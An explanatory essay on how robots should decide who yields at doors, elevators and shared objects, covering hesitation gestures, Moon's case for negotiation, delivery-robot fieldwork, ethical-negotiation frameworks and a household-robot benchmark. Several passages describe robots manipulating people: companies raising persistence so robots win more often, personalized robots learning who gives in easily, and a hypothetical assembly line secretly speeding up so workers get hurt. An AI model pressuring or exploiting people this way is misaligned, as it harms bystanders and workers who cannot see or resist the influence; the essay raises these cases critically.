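This robot always yields, so its movement is closer to a clearly signaled retreat than to the exchange Moon studied with the NHG. That may be enough at a door, where the robot has to get out of the way anyway and rolling backward both clears the path and shows its intent.

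### Hesitation as a sign of doubt

Researchers also use hesitation to show that a robot is unsure about its task, even when nobody else wants the object. For *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector and colleagues designed hesitant movements for robots that are uncertain about what they perceive. They cited recent work in which observers associated an arm's hesitant movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success. A robot that uses Moon's gestures to be considerate may therefore look as if it doesn't know what it is doing.

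Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026), in *Dance2Hesitate*, warned that people may read the same pause as deference in one setting and as a malfunction in another. They therefore kept the task fixed and collected many examples of hesitation. Fourteen dancers reached with slight, significant and extreme hesitancy for a Jenga tower, a stack of wooden blocks that topples easily. Eleven of them also guided a robot arm toward the tower by hand in the same three ways. The dataset contains 66 movements of the robot arm, 84 of the dancers' own arms and 70 of their whole bodies.

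The researchers suggest that a program trained on these examples could give designers a "hesitancy slider" for a robot's movements, whereas the AHP describes a single characteristic gesture. But the levels in the dataset are the ones the dancers were asked to perform, and onlookers might not see the same differences. The dancers also hesitated on request, in front of a tower nobody else was reaching for, while the students at the sponge were reacting to each other. A robot could learn many ways to look unsure from the dancers' movements, but it would need other data to learn when to give way.

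## Is negotiation an ethical way to decide who yields?

Generalizing from the elevator pilot, Moon suggested in her Robohub article that designers trying to build ethical robots might do better with robots that can "communicate and negotiate with the people they encounter to reach mutually agreeable outcomes" than with principles that settle every case in advance. The person and the robot would decide who should yield through an exchange at the time. This could be called interactive ethical decision-making, although Moon wrote only of "ethical decision-making capabilities".

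### The argument and its premises

Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What a robot should do depends on the context.
2. No survey or rule book can cover every context.
3. The people present know relevant facts that the robot lacks.
4. Survey respondents favored dialogue when the robot's errand was urgent.
5. Designers should therefore build robots that communicate and negotiate.

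The pilot supports premise 1 less than one might expect. The winning action depended only on the urgency of the mail, so a one-line rule, "ask if the mail is urgent, otherwise yield", reproduces it in all twelve scenarios. Context surely matters, but we know that more from common sense than from the survey.

Premise 2 is an assumption that is true as it stands, but a rule book doesn't need an entry for every context if it has a default, such as letting people go first. In her doctoral thesis, Moon gave a better reason for settling things on the spot. She noted that even after partners have agreed on a joint task, they often work out how, when and where to do it as they go along. This is convincing for a person and a robot at a workbench, but strangers at an elevator have no joint task to work out.

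Neither line of her research tested premise 3, though it is hard to doubt. Only the person at the elevator knows about the job interview, and whether the robot can find out depends on how the two communicate. A gesture shows that someone wants the object and how firmly, but it can't convey the reason as words can. A determined reach looks much the same whether the person is in pain or impatient. Negotiating by gesture reportedly resolved conflicts faster and improved the result on the shared task, but those benefits don't show whether the party with the greater need went first.

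Premise 4 is a finding, but it comes from only eight people, and they approved of a question, not of what the robot should do with the answer. Moon also didn't offer negotiation as a replacement for surveys. In the same article, she recommended collecting people's preferences to determine how robots should act in particular situations.

An example with invented numbers shows how asking can reduce the harm from delays. Suppose that waiting does 30 points of harm to a person in no hurry and 120 to a person in a hurry, while delaying an urgent package does 60 to its recipient. Seven people in ten are in no hurry. A robot that always yields causes an average of 60 points of harm, and one that always goes first causes 57. If the robot asks, and yields only to people in a hurry, the average falls to 39, or 44 if the conversation itself adds 5.

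This depends on people answering honestly. If everyone claimed to be in a hurry, the robot would always yield and the cost would be 65, which is worse than if it yielded without asking. Asking beats both fixed rules as long as fewer than about 62% of the people with time to spare pretend to be in a hurry.

### Influence in place of reasons

A robot can win a negotiation without having the better claim. Moon observes that people tend to yield to a very persistent robot, which is awkward for her argument because a company can choose how persistent its robots are. If the company doubled their persistence, they would probably get the elevator more often, even though their errands were no more urgent.

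Moon, Rismani and Van der Loos (2021), in *Ethics of Corporeal, Co-present Robots as Agents of Influence*, reviewed evidence that robots affect people by being in the room and moving. When researchers repeated a classic conformity experiment with robots in place of human confederates, people tended to follow the robots' suggestions over their own judgment, and did so more when the task was uncertain. In another experiment, people shared a table with a robot arm that reached out and pulled back, and they adjusted their own reaching to its rhythm. The situation is also uncertain when a person and a robot reach for the same object, so a hesitating arm may well have similar effects.

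Moon and colleagues knew of no real case of anyone exploiting this tendency to synchronize, but they could imagine an assembly line where the robots speed up without the workers' knowledge and the workers get hurt keeping pace. Moon had raised the same worry with Cole a year earlier, and said she hoped other researchers would accept that robots affect people's decisions and design robots with this in mind.

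Personalized robots could make the problem worse. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes robots that may recognize people across visits by their faces, speech or behavior, sometimes without their knowledge. It warns that personalized influence gets the least scrutiny where it is strongest. A delivery robot that remembers people this way could learn who gives in easily and hold out longest against them.

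The best reply is that people also influence one another when they negotiate, and nobody thinks this makes every negotiation unfair. Fairness depends on whether the influence is open and whether people can resist it. The 2021 review discusses two questions that the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for robots that nudge people: is the person aware of the nudge, and do they have control over it? Hesitation gestures do fairly well on control, since a person who keeps reaching will get the object once the robot gives up. They do less well on awareness, because the person can see the gesture but doesn't know how long the robot will persist or who chose that setting.

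Designers could tie a robot's persistence to how urgent its errand is, and never to how timid the person is. The objection would then lose much of its force, because a longer hesitation would at least be evidence of a stronger claim. Without such a limit, the robot's success shows only that someone set it to be more persistent.

### Whose interest the robot represents

When a robot asks for the elevator, it does so for somebody else, and the person it asks usually can't tell for whom.

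A salad shop owner in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that the shop used the delivery robots for promotion, not for the money. The city had designated both districts as places to demonstrate new technology. A pedestrian who stepped aside for a robot was therefore helping to deliver someone's lunch, but also helping to advertise the shop and demonstrate the technology.

People who worked on the street stepped aside for the robots and also made room for them in advance. One cargo driver moved his cart at lunchtime because he knew that two robots would come through together, and others cleared obstacles before the robots arrived. Human operators followed the robots in ordinary clothes and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders. So someone who could have answered for the robot was often nearby, but part of their job was to stay out of sight.

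One reply is that people often make claims on behalf of others, and a patient needs medication just as much when a robot carries it. Also, the Seoul robots honked or played a recorded message rather than negotiating, and Cheon and Shin attributed robot privilege partly to this one-way communication. Moon's proposal would give the pedestrian a chance to answer, so the fieldwork in some ways supports it.

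A two-way exchange would still be unequal, because the company can adjust its robots after thousands of encounters while the pedestrian has to improvise. Moon suggested that future robots might express how urgent their task is. This would help people decide whether to yield only if the claim is true and someone outside the company can check it, since the company could mark every errand as urgent.

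### Unclear signals and the burden on bystanders

Negotiation takes effort that bystanders haven't volunteered to make. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analyzed six hours of video of two cleaning robots at work in a major European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. All four stopped too. After a few seconds, they walked around the robot, which then set off into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull her child along, almost at a run, to get past.

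The robot had not been yielding, but nobody could have known that. When a robot stops, people can't tell whether it is letting them go first or is stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the halting problem.

Another clip shows a robot heading for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They moved apart to let it through. It stopped and wiggled slightly from side to side, and the second person made even more room. Then it turned and went around the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way. This complicates Moon's approach, because hesitation gestures are also small, jerky movements. Someone in a queue might not be able to tell whether a robot is offering them the right of way or can't find its path.

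The researchers picked clips that showed such trouble clearly, so we can't infer from the study how common it is. But the clips do show that it occurs with commercial robots in daily use.

Speech is clearer, but it requires attention. In *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues discussed robots that would share elevators with employees at a Korean technology company. A robot that announces its next move relies on people to make the encounter work. Hotel guests who meet the robot once may not mind, but office workers who meet it every day could soon find the announcements tiresome. Colombino and colleagues also doubted whether a robot should appear socially skilled at all, since people may then expect it to understand more than it does.

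Their findings also give reason to doubt fixed rules. In about 16 hours of video from an elevator lobby, people followed first come, first served only weakly. They drifted around the lobby, moved toward whichever elevator seemed likely to arrive next, and sometimes lost or renegotiated their place, so a robot programmed to respect the order of arrival would first have to work out what that order was.

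The reply to the airport study is that people there already had to work out who would yield, without any help from the robot. With a clear signal, the mother would not have had to run. People recognized hesitation in Moon's robot arms, but it is unknown whether they would recognize it in a wheeled robot in a crowded terminal. Until that is known, it would be sensible for a robot to treat a lack of response as a refusal to yield and get out of the way. People who don't notice the signal, or can't see it, would then lose nothing by failing to answer.

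### Control and efficiency

Moon's case for negotiation in shared tasks relies heavily on speed, but people may care more about being in charge. *A Machine Learning Approach To Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people moved an object with a robot. A conflict arose when the person changed the plan, for example by choosing a different place to park the object. The researchers compared four versions of the robot: one that used machine learning to detect the conflict and adapt, one that followed hand-made rules, one that never gave way, and one that always followed the person.

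The robot with machine learning performed best, but in the questionnaire afterwards, participants preferred the passive robot, which left them more control and demanded less of them. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Moon's remark that a robot that always yields is highly frustrating. But she also told Cole that people should think of a collaborative robot as "a tool, definitely", rather than a colleague, because this gives them a greater sense of freedom. The participants' preference fits better with that view, since people don't normally negotiate with their tools.

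A defender of negotiation can point out that the conflicts in this experiment arose because the person changed plans, so the robot had no one else's interests to protect. If a decision affects only the people working with the robot, it seems right to let them make it, even if the work takes longer. But at a hospital elevator, letting a visitor decide could make a patient upstairs wait. The preference of 20 people for an obedient partner is weak evidence about who should yield there.

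People can also keep a good deal of control when they negotiate with a robot. The person could always make the final decision, and workers could set the robot's persistence themselves, including to zero.

### Other ways to decide

Negotiation and predetermined decisions differ less than Moon's wording suggests, because someone must still write rules beforehand for when a negotiating robot asks, how long it persists and what it does with the answer. The approaches differ in how much they let the people present decide. Always giving people priority leaves them nothing to decide, but it requires no personal data and gives a company no persistence setting to abuse.

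In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) had robots negotiate with each other. In their main example, two robots push passengers in wheelchairs through an airport. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Both have used an app to tell their robots about their condition and ethical preferences, such as how much priority to give older people. When both robots need the same elevator, they exchange offers based on this information. In tests with pairs of real robots, the robots agreed in more than 73% of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average.

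That is much faster than a conversation, and it spares Alice and Bob an argument. But neither of them takes part when the conflict happens, as they would in Moon's approach. A bystander who hasn't filled in a profile has no robot to represent them, so the method can't settle the original dispute between a delivery robot and a stranger at the elevator.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) deals with a robot that two people want at once. The robot is the contested resource and has no errand of its own. Suppose it is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Alice and Bob have each ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority various conditions deserve, regardless of who has them. The robot adds up the ranks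 for the conditions that apply.

| | Alice's claim (small child, urgency) | Bob's claim (elderly) |
|---|---|---|
| By Alice's ranks | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| By Bob's ranks | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

The robot then argues for each side in turn and discloses one condition per round, starting with Bob's age. This is worth 2 by Alice's ranks, less than her own 7, so her side rejects it and answers with her child. That is worth 5 by Bob's ranks, more than his own 4, so his side accepts and the robot stays with Alice.

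The order of disclosure can matter. If the robot had mentioned Alice's urgency before the child, Bob's side would have compared 3 with 4 and refused. Since Bob has no further conditions to disclose, the published rule would end the negotiation without agreement. The robot would then apply a default such as first come, first served, which would also favor Alice, but only because she was there first.

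Reichert and colleagues made up ten users and worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, with either user as the one who interrupts. The program gave the expected answer in all 90 cases. This shows that it follows its own rules, but nobody asked real people whether the outcomes were fair. People could also exaggerate their needs to win. The researchers would have the robot verify some emergencies, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, and left fully strategic behavior to future work.

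The profiles do solve one problem with asking at the elevator. People rank the conditions before they know whom they will meet, and the ranks apply to everyone, so it is harder for them to invent a principle that suits them that day. But they must give the robot information about their health and values, whereas a stranger asked at the elevator could have made it wait with a few words.

### A blocked doorway as a test

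AI models can now conduct the kind of spoken exchange that Moon had in mind. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well models that process images and text control a simulated household robot. Its 750 scored episodes cover 15 social skills, one of which is negotiation and persuasion. In some episodes, a person occupies or takes something the robot needs. For example, a resident might stand in a doorway while on a phone call, or pick up the only pair of scissors just before the robot does.

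The robot passes the test if it asks, proposes an order or persuades the person, and then finishes its task once the way is clear. For example, it could say, "Sorry to interrupt your call. May I squeeze past?" It fails if it forces its way through, takes an object out of someone's hand or waits forever. A robot that always yields without speaking would fail whenever the resident did not move.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate, at 83.5% of episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 82.0%. Negotiation was one of the three weakest skills, which had pass rates of 63.4% to 67.8% when averaged over the best model from each developer, compared with about 88% for the three strongest. The negotiation score also covers disputes between residents and requests that conflict with ethics or safety rules, so it doesn't measure how often a robot gets through a doorway.

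LUDIUS tests what a robot says and does, but not the timing that hesitation gestures depend on. Simulated time stops while the model computes its response, and the simulated residents' reactions are mostly scripted. A model could do well on the benchmark and still respond too slowly when a person and the robot reach for the same scissors.

The scoring also assumes that the robot's errand should go ahead. Kim and colleagues define negotiation as offering terms that each party can decline, yet the robot passes a doorway episode only if it completes its task. A test closer to Moon's question would include residents with a good reason to stay where they are, and would fail a robot that talked them into moving.
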